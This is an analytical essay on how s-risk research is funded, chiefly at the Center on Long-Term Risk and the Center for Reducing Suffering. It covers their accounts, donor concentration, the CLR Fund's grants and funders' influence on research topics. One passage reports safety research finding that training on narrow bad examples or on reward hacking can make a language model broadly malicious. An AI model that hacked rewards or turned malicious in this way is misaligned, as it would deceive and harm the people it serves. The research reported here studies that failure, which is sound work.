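In 2024 donations jumped to £172,252, but the accounts show no Gift Aid. If all of it had come from British taxpayers, CLR could have claimed about £43,000. Most of the new money probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from donors abroad or a company. CLR may also have started recording forwarded gifts on a different line. The fall in grants' share from 99.6 to 92.4 percent is therefore weak evidence that CLR had become less dependent on large donors, and a single person could have given most of the £172,252.

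### Money from related parties

The accounts also state how much CLR received from related parties.

| Period | Donated income | From related parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,025 | £2,731,439 | 81% |
| 2023 | £3,031,864 | £1,631,234 | 54% |
| 2024 | £2,266,144 | £471,584 | 21% |

None of the three reports names the related parties that gave this money. The notes identify EAF only as the source of the furniture, equipment and building improvements. Elsewhere, all three reports describe EAF and Polaris as affiliated organizations that support CLR, so both are obvious candidates. But the accountants may not have classed every affiliate in the trustees' report as a related party.

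The whole fall in CLR's donated income between 2023 and 2024 came from related parties, which gave about £1.16 million less. Other donors gave £394,000 more, a rise of 28 percent. The simplest explanation is that Polaris or EAF gave less. EAF was closing down, and Polaris may have made unusually large payments in 2023 to help CLR through the shortfall.

A second possibility is that Polaris gave as much as before but no longer counted as a related party. After Donnelly left CLR's board in July 2023, only one founder of Polaris remained on it. Whether one shared board member makes two charities related depends on how much influence that person has. If the accountants decided that the remaining founder had too little, they would have left Polaris's donations out of the related-party total.

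The two explanations imply different limits on how much CLR depended on its largest funder in 2024. If Polaris still counted as a related party, its direct gifts were at most 21 percent of donated income, but if it didn't, it could have supplied as much as 79 percent.

### How concentrated was the funding?

The related-party share can be higher than the share that came from CLR's largest original donors, because it may combine Polaris's own money with hundreds of small gifts forwarded by EAF. It can also be lower, because it may leave out a very large donor with no tie to CLR.

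For 2023, at least, outsiders can estimate Tallinn's share. SFF's grant of $1,327,000 was worth about £1.06 million at $1.25 to the pound, or 35 percent of the £3.03 million donors gave that year. This assumes that the whole grant appears in the 2023 accounts, which is likely but not certain for a grant recommended in the first half of the year.

The £1.63 million from related parties may include the grant. It would if a related charity, such as EAF's American affiliate, received the money first and passed it on. The table shows both cases.

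| Source in 2023 | Grant outside the related-party total | Grant inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | 35% | 35% |
| Other money from related parties | 54% | 19% |
| Everyone else | 11% | 46% |

If the grant was outside the total, Tallinn and CLR's related parties together supplied 89 percent of donated income. If all the related-party money came from Polaris, that 89 percent came from just two donors. If £300,000 of the related-party money was instead small gifts from unconnected people, forwarded by EAF, Polaris's share would fall to 44 percent and the two donors' combined share to 79 percent.

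If the grant was part of the total, we can tell much less from the accounts. The "everyone else" row would contain about £1.4 million from unknown sources, which might be one wealthy person or a few dozen people. The two largest donors could together have given as much as 81 percent or, if many people gave the rest, not much more than Tallinn's 35 percent.

The grant was probably outside the related-party total, because SFF lists CLR itself as the recipient and nobody on CLR's board is known to control SFF or Tallinn's giving. Tallinn therefore most likely supplied about a third of the money in 2023 and related parties about half, with Polaris probably the largest of them. Whether or not that total included the grant, one person supplied at least a third of CLR's donated income in the year it recovered.

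The answer is probably different for the first period, because SFF's 2021 grant of $1,218,000 went to EAF's American affiliate. If EAF passed it on before the end of 2022 and CLR counted EAF as a related party, the grant was part of the £2.73 million. Tallinn would then have supplied about 27 percent of donated income, and other related-party money would have made up 54 percent.

The same method doesn't work for 2024, when SFF lists no grant to CLR. Unrelated donors gave about £1.79 million that year, but the accounts don't name any of them.

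### The end of the Effective Altruism Foundation

In 2024, EAF decided to close and began its liquidation, the process of settling its debts and distributing whatever is left. It transferred restricted and unrestricted donations to CLR that year. The accounts don't give the amount, but it was at most £471,584 if EAF was a related party. EAF very likely was one, since CLR received £9,002 in restricted money from related parties in 2024 and none in 2023. EAF finished its operations in 2025.

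Some of the transferred money was probably not new to CLR. EAF had been holding gifts that donors intended for CLR, and CLR already counted such money in its broader reserves. If a donor gave EAF £100,000 for CLR in 2022 and EAF sent it on in 2024, CLR would report £100,000 more income in 2024, but the transfer would not change its runway by the broader measure. CLR also can't expect any final transfers to recur.

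Donors who gave through EAF now need another way to give. Some of their gifts may appear in future accounts as donations, or as grants from a different platform. The share of income labelled as grants could then change again, even if the same people give the same amounts.

Community Foundation Ireland, which CLR lists among its institutional donors, may be another intermediary. CLR gives no date, amount or purpose for the foundation's support, and none of the three audited reports mentions it. The foundation could have made a grant from its own money or forwarded a gift from a private donor who wanted tax relief or anonymity. A donor who gave through the foundation may also have given to CLR in other ways, so it is too early to count the foundation as a fourth independent funder.

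CLR's list of institutional donors is also incomplete. CLR says in all three audited reports that it receives grants from charitable foundations "in the UK and overseas", but the four institutions listed on its website are Swiss, American and Irish. At least one British foundation has therefore supported CLR without being listed. It may have been a donation platform, since CLR collected gifts through Giving What We Can's platform when a British charity ran it.

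### Funding after 2024

In 2025, staff departures replaced finances as CLR's most urgent problem. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January, and one of his two successors, Mia Taylor, left in August. In CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the new leadership wrote that staff departures had significantly affected community building. The summer fellowship took four people, down from ten the year before, despite a record number of applications. CLR said it had kept the group small to choose the strongest applicants and mentor them well.

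In December 2025 CLR asked donors for $400,000 for 2026 so that it could expand while keeping 12 months of reserves. Three years earlier it had needed money to avoid further cuts. It now hoped to hire one to three researchers to study AI systems experimentally, one researcher for more conceptual work and one community coordinator. Some of the money would pay for the computing needed for experiments on large AI models. The $400,000 was about an eighth of what CLR had spent in 2024, so it must have expected to pay for most of its work from other income or reserves.

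CLR has received grants for particular projects from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. CLR has not published the amounts. The grants helped pay for a study of how training might make AI systems spiteful, meaning willing to harm others even if it leaves themselves worse off. The researchers train models on games in which one player can gain only if another loses, then test whether the models become spiteful in other situations.

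The Foresight Institute appears to be a new source of money for CLR. CAIF is less clearly one, because it may have paid for its grant with founding money from Macroscopic, which already funded CLR.

In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that eight people had joined its summer fellowship, twice as many as in 2025. It also wrote that "very limited capacity" was slowing its research on how AI systems could bargain without destructive conflict.

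As of April 2026, the Charity Commission's register had no 2025 accounts for CLR, which has until October 31, 2026 to file them. CLR filed each of its first three sets of accounts within two days of the deadline.

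## Small recipients

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020. It spends about a twentieth as much as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CRS began 2021 with £5,062, and pay made up 96 percent of its spending in both 2021 and 2022. CLR spent more on its office in 2024 than CRS reported spending in total from 2021 to 2024.

The first row of the table comes from the Center for Reducing Suffering's *2021 Year in Review and Our Plans for 2022* (2022), the third from its *Year in Review 2023* (2023) and the last from its *2024 Financial Report* (2024). The figures for 2022 come from a separate budget report (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023).

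| Period | Donations | Spending | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £77,803 | £81,477 | £1,388 |
| 2022 | £171,067 | £101,866 | £70,589 |
| January to October 2023 | £94,870 | £75,555 | £88,286 |
| January to October 2024 | £102,550 | £89,939 | £57,646 |

The last row contains at least one error. For 2024, CRS gives the same opening balance as for 2023 and the same total funds as for 2022, to the penny, so somebody probably left old numbers in the report. If the donations, spending and closing balance are correct, CRS began 2024 with about £45,000. That would mean its balance fell far faster than usual in the last weeks of 2023, since it had £88,286 in October and was spending around £7,600 a month. The 2024 spending figure does match its own breakdown.

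Outsiders have little to check these summaries against. Charity Navigator lists the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) as a tax-exempt American charity but hasn't rated it, because it hasn't received the public data it needs to do so.

### Individual donors, but how many?

Since its review of 2021, CRS has repeatedly said that individual donors supply all its money. It does not name them or say how many there are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also lists no grants to CRS, so CRS does not appear to share CLR's institutional funders.

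Individual donors may still give large amounts. Donations more than doubled in 2022, and CRS seems to have expected the increase, since in January of that year it predicted that its total funds would be about twice as large as in 2021. A charity that relied on hundreds of modest gifts could hardly have predicted such a jump, so one or two people may already have promised large sums. The prediction may also have been an optimistic target that CRS happened to meet.

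The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) describes its supporters only as "a diverse group of individuals" and says that donations do not influence its aims. Some of the same people may also support CLR, since someone who finances a grantmaker can make personal gifts too.

Donors can still affect which projects go ahead. In its year-end appeal, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2023) invited them to pay for a video series on suffering-focused ethics, publicity for Vinding's next book or professional audiobook recordings, and warned that these might not happen otherwise. It had reserves for about nine months and wanted enough for 12 to 18.

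### A cheap team

In 2021 the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) hired Teo Ajantaival as a researcher and Winston Oswald-Drummond to work on operations and outreach. CRS asked for $100,000 in its *Year in Review 2022* (2023), partly to hire a communications manager, and had filled that post by the end of 2023. Its team list then also included Simon Knutsson, the critic of the Effective Altruism Foundation's communication guidelines.

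In an appeal on the EA Forum, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its usual budget at about $125,000 a year and its next budget at $200,000 or more. Its team grew from three people to seven in late 2025. A reader was puzzled, because at some organizations $125,000 would pay for one person. A co-founder explained that many of the seven worked part-time, so the team was equivalent to about five full-time staff, that pay was moderate, and that he did not need a regular salary.

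Even a budget of $200,000 is only $40,000 for each of those five, before other costs. The co-founder's unpaid work is in effect a donation that does not appear in the accounts. If he had to take another job, CRS would need money for a replacement.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) had $75,000 in reserve when it set a goal of $200,000 in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Half of that would allow it to keep its most important staff. The full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time people, fewer than it already had, so CRS presumably expected to cover the rest from reserves, other income or unpaid work. It was also looking into applying for outside funding, so it may not rely entirely on individuals for much longer.

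### How an independent researcher gets paid

People who study s-risks outside these organizations need another source of income. In November 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) launched the EAF Fund, later the CLR Fund, which could pay them. *Launching the EAF Fund* estimated that the fund would give out between $400,000 and $1.5 million in its first year. In 2019 it gave out only a little over half the lower figure, although its first call for applications (EAF Fund, 2019) listed about $800,000 as available.

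A researcher can apply at any time. Three fund managers assess the application, sometimes with advice from outside experts, and decide by simple majority. EAF or CLR then pays the researcher, or a university or charity on the researcher's behalf. The managers are most interested in research on CLR's priorities, but they will consider anyone who might do good work on s-risks later. Universities may add overheads of up to 10 percent of a project's direct costs. CLR and its affiliated projects can't receive grants, because that would be a conflict of interest.

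When EAF launched the fund, a reader asked whether its managers saw human extinction as a comparatively good outcome. One of them replied that their personal views differed, but that the fund would avoid anything mildly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's current *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants, all but four of them for individuals or, in one case, a small team. Twelve paid for university study and account for about two-fifths of the money. Another four were teaching buy-outs, which temporarily free an academic from teaching.

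Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the beginner's guide to s-risks, received $36,081 for one semester of his doctorate in statistics at the University of Michigan. The grant covered his tuition and four months of living expenses at $2,700 a month. Without it, he would have had to teach an introductory class. He estimated that it would free 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours, so each hour cost the fund about $160. Two further grants brought the total to $83,343. The managers were also funding him for the work he might do later, and he did go on to work on s-risks.

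The largest grant, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in 2021 for a two-year project led by the computer scientist Michael Wellman. His team wanted to improve a method for studying games through simulation, and to use it to design and test AI systems that bargain. The money paid for a graduate student, part of Wellman's and a senior scientist's time, travel and computing. The fund managers disagreed about how useful the research would be, but they trusted Wellman's record and hoped his tools would help other researchers.

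The fund has supported Timothy Chan at several stages of his career. It gave him $6,393 in 2021 to spend four months in Beijing alongside people working on global priorities, $85,144 in 2022 for a master's degree in computer science, and £9,000 in 2024 for a joint project testing AI models for punitive behaviour.

The fund's managers paid for a master's degree for Johannes Treutlein, who did not plan to make s-risks his main subject, and for research by Jaime Sevilla, who they thought was unlikely to do so. They hoped both would occasionally contribute to s-risk research. Counting all of the fund's spending as s-risk research would therefore overstate how much was spent on it.

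### How much the fund has paid

The table shows the CLR Fund's published list in dollars, converted at the exchange rates of the time. When the fund paid a grant in stages, the whole amount appears in the year of the first payment.

| Year | Grants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,000 |
| 2019 | 6 | $223,000 |
| 2020 | 5 | $354,000 |
| 2021 | 7 | $531,000 |
| 2022 | 8 | $193,000 |
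| 2023 | 5 | $98,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $171,000 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 |
| January to March 2026 | 2 | $6,600 |

The total is about $1.6 million in seven and a half years, less than CLR spends in a single year.

In its audited accounts for the 18 months to the end of 2022, the Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) reported no grants of its own and nine that EAF made on its advice, worth $304,350 in total. But the fund's list shows about $680,000 in payments for the same months. The accounts may leave out grants that EAF had approved before CLR took over the research project.

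The two records agree more closely for later years. The accounts for 2023 show three grants by CLR, totalling £31,533, and four that it recommended, totalling £63,900. The EAF grants on the list add up to almost exactly £63,900, but the list omits about £16,000 of CLR's own grants. An older version of CLR's *CLR Fund* page gives the year's total as eight grants and $132,500.

For 2024, the accounts show three grants by CLR, totalling £128,874, and four recommended grants, totalling £9,724. The list shows nine payments by CLR, totalling about £131,000, and one by EAF of £3,200. The two totals for CLR are close, but the accounts and the list use different definitions of a single grant.

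Since the end of 2024, the fund has listed only three grants, totaling less than $8,000. The largest, $5,000, paid Matt Hampton to model the conditions under which particular harmful scenarios could occur. The fund may have been running out of money. At the end of 2024, CLR's total funds were about £138,000 more than its free reserves, and that difference includes equipment as well as the CLR Fund. The fund's balance at CLR could therefore have paid for at most one more year of grants like 2024's. Fewer good applicants may also have come forward, or the managers may have had less time to look for them.

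### New donors or the same ones?

At first, EAF hoped the fund would bring in new money, and expected donations from individual effective altruists, professional poker players and perhaps other large donors. It rejected the name "S-risk Fund" because it thought the name would make it harder to raise money from people such as poker players. One reader objected that these donors might give because they knew EAF's staff, not because they cared about s-risks. EAF replied that it always told donors the fund was about reducing suffering in the long-term future.

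If poker players gave on that basis, the fund did widen the donor base, because few of them would have sought out s-risk research on their own. The fund had $68,638 in late November 2018 and about $800,000 the following July. Between those dates, EAF ran a campaign in which other donors matched gifts to the fund. But some of the $800,000 may have come from Open Philanthropy, which made its grant that July. EAF said the grant was partly for grantmaking.

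The fund now seems less likely to bring in new donors, because anyone who wants to give to it has to contact CLR first. Giving What We Can's *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* describes the fund to donors, but its only evidence of cost-effectiveness is that the fund works on a high-impact cause and has a "reasonably promising approach".

CLR's accounts also suggest that some of the money may have come from its usual funders. The fund held £118,787 at the end of 2022, but CLR paid out £160,407 in grants over the next two years. At least £41,620 must have come from later gifts to the fund or from CLR's general income. If it came from general income, CLR was passing on money from the same few donors who paid for its own staff.

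People close to CLR decide who gets the money, whoever the donors are. Two of the three current managers, Baumann and Stefan Torges, have joined CLR's board, and their two votes are enough to approve a grant. The third, Emery Cooper, is a former CLR researcher who moved to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that Macroscopic Ventures helped establish under its original name.

Several recipients were also close to CLR. Treutlein, Kaj Sotala and Tobias Pulver were former staff members, and two of the three managers had worked with Treutlein and with Pulver. The managers said that they had considered the conflict of interest carefully and that grants within their network were especially cost-effective. In 2024, two people received small grants to work with CLR's staff before joining CLR as fellows. This did not break the rule against grants to CLR, but CLR benefited from their work.

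The fund has also funded people well outside this circle. Wellman's project and a year of research by the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed together received about a fifth of all the money. Such a grant is extra support for an established professor, but a student or independent researcher may depend on it for food and rent.

CRS's judgement is not fully independent either. Baumann co-founded it, and Brian Tomasik, one of the fund's first managers, advises it. In December 2021, the fund made a personal grant of $7,000 to Oswald-Drummond, whom CRS had hired that year, for a consultant to help him get into a better university.

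When one funder gives little, researchers can sometimes get money from another. Modeling Cooperation, a project on how to defuse races to build powerful technologies, asked the CLR Fund for $75,000 in 2019 and received $20,000 because the fund's managers doubted its research plan. A project of the same name has received far more through SFF, whose assessors apparently rated it more highly.

Researchers can also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. In *December 2021*, Bergal expected smaller funders to give less than the fund needed, so that it would rely mainly on larger ones. A researcher whom CLR's managers had turned down would have different judges there, but might still be funded partly by Jaan Tallinn, who has given to that fund too.

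## How dependence on a few funders affected size and agenda

Research on s-risks has had five main sources of money. The table compares them, including what happened when the support or the recipient changed.

| Source | Motive | Conditions | Regularity | Ties to the recipient | When something changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals giving to EAF, to 2019 | Mixed: poverty, animals, the long-term future | Earmarks possible until the end of 2018 | Yearly pledges, but a few donors gave 80% | Unknown | EAF dropped projects that many of them had chosen |
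| Open Philanthropy | Bringing two parts of the movement together | None published, but it hoped for more work on shared aims | One grant over two years | Its investigator worked with EAF on communication guidelines | CLR's budget kept growing on other money |
| Polaris, now Macroscopic | Better lives for future generations | None published | Apparently repeated, amounts unpublished | Shared founders, trustees and staff | CLR cut its 2023 budget by 30%, probably because of Polaris's losses |
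| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Survival and flourishing of sentient life | None: general support | Four uneven grants, 2021–2026 | None on record | CLR still had about 12 months of reserves after the grant fell by 85% |
| Individuals giving to CRS | Reducing suffering | Donors can pay for particular projects | Every year since 2021 | Unknown | No large loss on record |

The worst shock to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) probably came from Polaris, its closest funder. The trustees they shared may have given CLR an early warning, but they couldn't replace money that Polaris no longer had. Open Philanthropy had doubts about CLR and gave only one grant. The end of that grant did little visible damage because CLR had found other funders by then.

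CLR's ties to Macroscopic go beyond the Macroscopic founders on its board. Stefan Torges, who ran CLR's operations and became a trustee in 2023, has also been managing director at Macroscopic. He oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants there, according to *Stefan Torges*, a staff profile from Forethought, the research group he later joined. If he held that job while he was a CLR trustee, Macroscopic had more influence on the board than it had through its founders alone.

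### Did scarce money keep the field small?

The best evidence that dependence on a few funders affected the field's size comes from late 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had planned to expand all of its community building, but after the budget cut it would run another introductory fellowship, summer fellowship and retreat only if resources allowed. In its appeal for 2023, CLR warned that without wider outreach in effective altruism, the community's growth would "stagnate at its current low rate".

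Both fellowships survived, with ten people joining the summer programme in 2023 and 23 taking part in a six-week online introduction early the next year. The lasting damage was a delay in hiring. Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, said community building had progressed slowly in 2023 because the staff who did it had left and uncertainty about funding had kept CLR from hiring another community manager immediately.

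CLR eventually hired Winston Oswald-Drummond, who had joined the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) two years earlier. If he left CRS to take the job, the hire moved an experienced person from one s-risk group to another without making the field any larger. This limits how much funding can expand a field this small, at least until new people have had time to train.

Community building at the Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) shrank again in 2024 and 2025, but this time CLR had money. In its accounts, CLR attributed the reduction in late 2024 to new leadership, a change of strategy and the end of temporary contracts. It had more than 12 months of reserves when the trustees signed those accounts in October 2025. CLR had planned to hire three researchers that year, but its annual review lists one, Daniel Tan, who came from the summer fellowship. It also lost its research director in August.

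Dependence on a few funders can still keep an organization small when it has plenty of money, because it needs larger reserves. According to the Center on Long-term Risk, three months of operating expenses were about £452,000 in 2024. Raising the reserves target from six months to twelve therefore ties up about £904,000, more than CLR spent on all its staff that year. A charity with steadier income could have spent some of that money on researchers. But this is a one-time cost, and CLR could cover it only because donors had given more than it spent.

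The number of suitable people seems to be a tighter limit. In 2022 CLR had individual contact with more than 150 people who might contribute to its mission, and guessed that five to ten of them could turn out to be really valuable. Ten would have been a large addition to a field that 80,000 Hours put at fewer than 50 people. But by that guess, CLR's few staff had to talk to at least 15 people to find each one.

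Some of the summer fellows CLR trained also went on to other organizations, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at CLR, moved to OpenAI because he was mostly forecasting AI progress and thought this was easier inside an AI company, an advantage that a higher salary at CLR would not have given him. He wrote in a testimonial that he had been very happy at CLR and might return.

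CLR also chose to limit its outreach. It said in its 2023 appeal that being careful in how it communicated about s-risks left it with fewer ways to reach people. Its 2019 guidelines give one reason for this care, the fear that a pessimistic reader might turn to violence. Publicity about which threats would cause the most suffering could also help someone who wanted to make such threats. CLR had not published most of its 2022 research on AI conflict, and much of its later work on when to intervene also remains private, so students can't read this work and become interested in it.

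A reader of Clifton's review asked whether a shortage of talent was now the main problem, given that many good candidates were applying for entry-level places. Clifton replied that talent and funding were both important constraints. He thought giving about $100,000 a year could do a lot of good, but that people well suited to direct work on s-risks still had a strong case for doing that instead. This was at the end of 2023, when CLR was $770,000 short of its target budget for 2024.

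Money for reducing catastrophic risks in general is plentiful. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said in a job advertisement that it expected to allocate around $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety and preventing biological catastrophes, and described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained". But s-risk groups lack both researchers and funders who regard their work as a priority, largely because few people share their concern.

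A shortage of money therefore explains part of what happened in 2023, but not much of the field's size since then. It may have had a larger effect over the long run, because students who saw no jobs in the field in 2018 would probably have chosen other careers, though nobody has measured how many did.

### Did the funders choose the topics?

CLR's research has changed a lot since 2013. The table lists its main topics alongside the money available at the time. The topics up to 2022 are based on the simplified history in CLR's 2023 appeal.

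| Period | Main topics | Known funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | What s-risks are and how they might arise | Individuals |
| 2016–2019 | First journal articles, and possible interventions such as surrogate goals | Individuals, then Open Philanthropy from July 2019 |
| 2019–2022 | Conflict and cooperation between AI systems | Open Philanthropy until 2021, CERR (later Polaris), Tallinn from 2021 |
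| 2022–2024 | Safe Pareto improvements, spite, and first tests of language models | Polaris and Tallinn |
| 2025–2026 | Personas of language models, and safe Pareto improvements | Macroscopic, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, plus project grants |

Surrogate goals are an example of this work. Suppose one AI system protects a group of people, and another threatens to torture them unless it gets its way. The first system's designers could have given it a second goal that it cares about just as much, such as preventing anyone from displaying a certain meaningless pattern. The other system could then gain as much by threatening to display the pattern as by threatening torture. If negotiations fail, it displays the pattern instead of torturing people.

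This is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as it would have been otherwise, however the bargaining turns out. It is difficult to make this work in practice because the other side has to believe that the surrogate goal is real, and the designers must not make their system easier to exploit. CLR has also studied when AI systems would adopt such arrangements without outside help, since promoting them in those cases would achieve little.

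The timing of the change in 2019 fits what one would expect if Open Philanthropy had set the agenda. Within months of the grant, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was presenting a research agenda called "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", which was the sort of work Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage.

But the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was interested in AI before the grant. It was already concentrating on s-risks from advanced AI when Torges and Vollmer published its plans for 2019, and CLR dates the early development of surrogate goals to between 2016 and 2019. EAF's researchers also had a lot of freedom. In its plans for 2020, EAF called its topics a "menu" and expected the researchers' own ideas and motivation to decide much of what it published. The menu included topics outside the main agenda: sadism, the rights of digital minds and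 the foundations of ethics. Open Philanthropy probably influenced how EAF talked about the future more than what it studied.

The early interests the EA Forum lists for CERR, such as decision theory and game theory, were closer to CLR's. But people from EAF's circle had founded CERR, so the match may simply reflect interests shared by people on both sides of the grant.

CLR's turn towards experiments on language models also began before the funding shortfall. In 2022 it was developing a dataset to test how such models reason about cooperation, and it cited several arguments for experimenting with existing AI systems. In 2023 its researchers and outside colleagues created "Welfare Diplomacy", a version of the board game Diplomacy designed for research on cooperation, and tested several models on it.

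The largest recent change came in February 2025. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), argued that many promising ways of reducing s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community. Taylor and Cook wanted CLR to build a reputation with these groups through research that outsiders could easily follow. They listed three possible research topics: the personas that models develop, the behaviour of several AI systems in long interactions, and AI assistants for research on strategy.

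CLR chose to work on personas, which are broad patterns of behaviour, such as being helpful or malicious, that a model carries from one situation to another. It took part in the original research on "emergent misalignment", which found that training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. CLR later found that training on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) can have the same effect. It also led work on inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

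A lack of money could have encouraged the change. CLR's income from related parties had fallen by more than £1.1 million in 2024, and a group that needs new donors has good reason to choose research that outsiders can judge. But CLR had ample reserves, and it cited access to AI companies as its reason. Its leadership had also just changed, and new directors often have new priorities.

Changes in AI explain more than either of these. In 2013, volunteers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) could not run experiments on the personas of language models and had to reason about machines that did not exist. By 2023, CLR could test GPT-4 and Claude directly. CLR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up the work on emergent misalignment. AI companies do not depend on grants from s-risk funders, so something else must have caused their interest in the subject, and it may have caused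 CLR's too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has not followed Macroscopic, one of its funders, into information security, control of AI chips or AI welfare, which suggests that it doesn't simply follow its funders. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two streams of research, model personas and safe Pareto improvements. But these overlap with Macroscopic's interest in conflict between AI systems, so the funder had no obvious reason to object.

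Grants for particular projects give a funder more direct influence. The Foresight Institute, which distributes about $5 million a year, has moved from general applications to requests for specific work in 39 areas. One of its four main categories covers safe interactions between several AI systems. An applicant who needs money will naturally choose a project that fits the list. Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) both supported CLR's experiments on spite. CLR may not have been able to afford the experiments without the grants, but the idea seems to have been its own, since it had already published work in 2023 on making AI systems less spiteful.

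### Influence on the funder

Ideas also moved from the researchers to the funder. CLR has advised Macroscopic on its grantmaking. EAF's plans in late 2019 listed s-risks from "hatred, sadism, and other kinds of malevolence" as a very important topic, and malevolence is now one of Macroscopic's priorities. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published their post on malevolent actors on April 29, 2020, more than three years before the EA Forum listed the subject among Macroscopic's interests.

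It's hard to tell whether a recipient persuaded the funder here, because the same few people write the research and help run the funder. Althaus co-founded the grantmaker in 2019, the year before he wrote the post, so he may have brought the idea with him. Other people may also have persuaded Macroscopic, since the danger of a dictator with advanced AI has become easier to imagine.

Funders can also shape a field by choosing which groups to support, even if they change no one's mind. A reader of EAF's plans for 2020 suggested having two organizations, one for s-risks and one to promote suffering-focused ethics, and something close to that happened. CLR, which had institutional money, concentrated on AI, while CRS, which depended on individuals, kept writing about ethics. A funder who cared most about ethics might have produced the opposite result. But CRS was still only looking into applying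 for outside funding in 2025, so there is no sign that institutions had turned it down.

### Why a few funders might be better

Raising money from a few large donors is cheap. In 2024 CLR spent £8,353 on fundraising, or about 0.4 pence for each pound donated, and the proportion was almost the same in 2023. EAF's old service for tax-deductible gifts cost about 4 cents per dollar just to pass the money on, because it had to handle thousands of donations. CLR's figure may leave out time that senior staff spent talking to funders, but even a cost several times higher would be low.

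Committed funders can also wait for results. Clifton wrote at the end of 2023 that CLR had accumulated a lot of "research debt", meaning findings it had not yet written up for others. A funder who knows the staff can read private drafts and judge the work. Someone deciding whether to give $50 would have had little basis for judging it, because they can see only what CLR publishes. Private research may therefore need a few well-informed funders, despite the disadvantages of relying on them.

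EAF sought donors who shared its aims. It offered to set up donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants over time, for "value-aligned" people who gave at least $100,000 over two years. Donors who already share a charity's aims are less likely to push it towards something else, but also less likely to notice mistakes that they and the charity both make.

A large funder may also take responsibility for a whole field. If a global catastrophe from AI or biotechnology happened because nobody provided the money to prevent it, Coefficient Giving would consider itself responsible. This attitude could protect neglected work better than hundreds of donors who each assume someone else will pay. But it helps only if the funder agrees that the work is valuable and has the staff to assess it, and Coefficient Giving was short of staff.

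### Why many might be better

The most obvious advantage of having many donors is resilience. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in any year. A charity with one funder then has a 10 percent chance of losing all its funding. If four independent funders each pay a quarter of its costs, the chance of losing everything falls to one in 10,000, and the chance of losing at least half is about 5 percent. But the chance of losing at least one funder rises to 34 percent, so the charity will face small losses more often.

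The calculation works only if the funders are independent. If all four keep their wealth in cryptocurrency, one crash could end their funding at the same time. The same could happen with several donors who own shares in AI companies, as Macroscopic did after it invested in Anthropic. CLR's trustees list the loss of funding among the charity's main risks, and they respond by monitoring the diversity of its income and keeping substantial reserves.

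Having many donors can also make an organization more credible. Longview Philanthropy argues that support from its Emerging Challenges Fund, which has more than 2,000 individual donors, helps some groups that need to show independence from major funders and the AI industry. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the AI safety research group FAR.AI presents its range of institutional funders as a vote of confidence that helps establish it as an independent institution. Both organizations had an interest in making this argument because they were raising or announcing money.

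Longview's fund requires a transparent public case that appeals to a wide range of donors. CLR would find it difficult to make such a case while it keeps much of its research private. The requirement might improve CLR's communication, but it could exclude valuable work that is too strange or too sensitive to explain to 2,000 people.

Knutsson argues for outside scrutiny and writes that he understands why few people in these circles criticize them publicly, since it might hurt their chances of getting a job or a grant. A researcher with two possible funders rather than ten may keep quiet to avoid offending one, even if neither would retaliate. Knutsson was able to join CRS, which individual donors support, after publicly criticizing EAF and Open Philanthropy.

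Small donors can check a charity's independence only if they know who else is paying. An earlier version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page listed Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Irish community foundation as examples of institutional donors, but not Polaris, whose support was disclosed in the audited accounts. The current page lists Macroscopic first.

It would probably be better for s-risk research to depend on a few unconnected institutions than on a single funder or thousands of donors. The work is too unusual to attract that many donors soon, and the events of 2022 showed the danger of relying heavily on one. Three or four funders could still read private research, and CLR's current reserves could carry it through the loss of any one of them.

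### Looking for new donors

EAF's early attempts to reach new donors mostly failed, and by the end of 2019 it had dropped a plan to advise wealthy people on philanthropy. CLR later tried to give different donors different reasons to support it. In its 2023 appeal, it mentioned not only s-risks but also conflict between AI systems, general research on the long-term future, and acausal interactions, in which agents that never communicate still take account of how their decisions are related. Someone who rejected suffering-focused ethics could support any of these additional areas. CLR got through the shortfall, but mainly with help from large donors it already had.

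Of CLR's most recent sources of money, only the Foresight Institute appears to be entirely new. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began with Macroscopic's money, and Moskovitz's fortune had already paid for the 2019 grant to EAF. But more money is becoming available for related research. In June 2026 CAIF announced the $10 million call for research with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British agency ARIA. CLR's work on bargaining could fit such a program, although none of these partners is on record as a CLR funder. Money from Google DeepMind would also raise a new question about CLR's independence, because CLR hopes to influence how AI companies train their systems.

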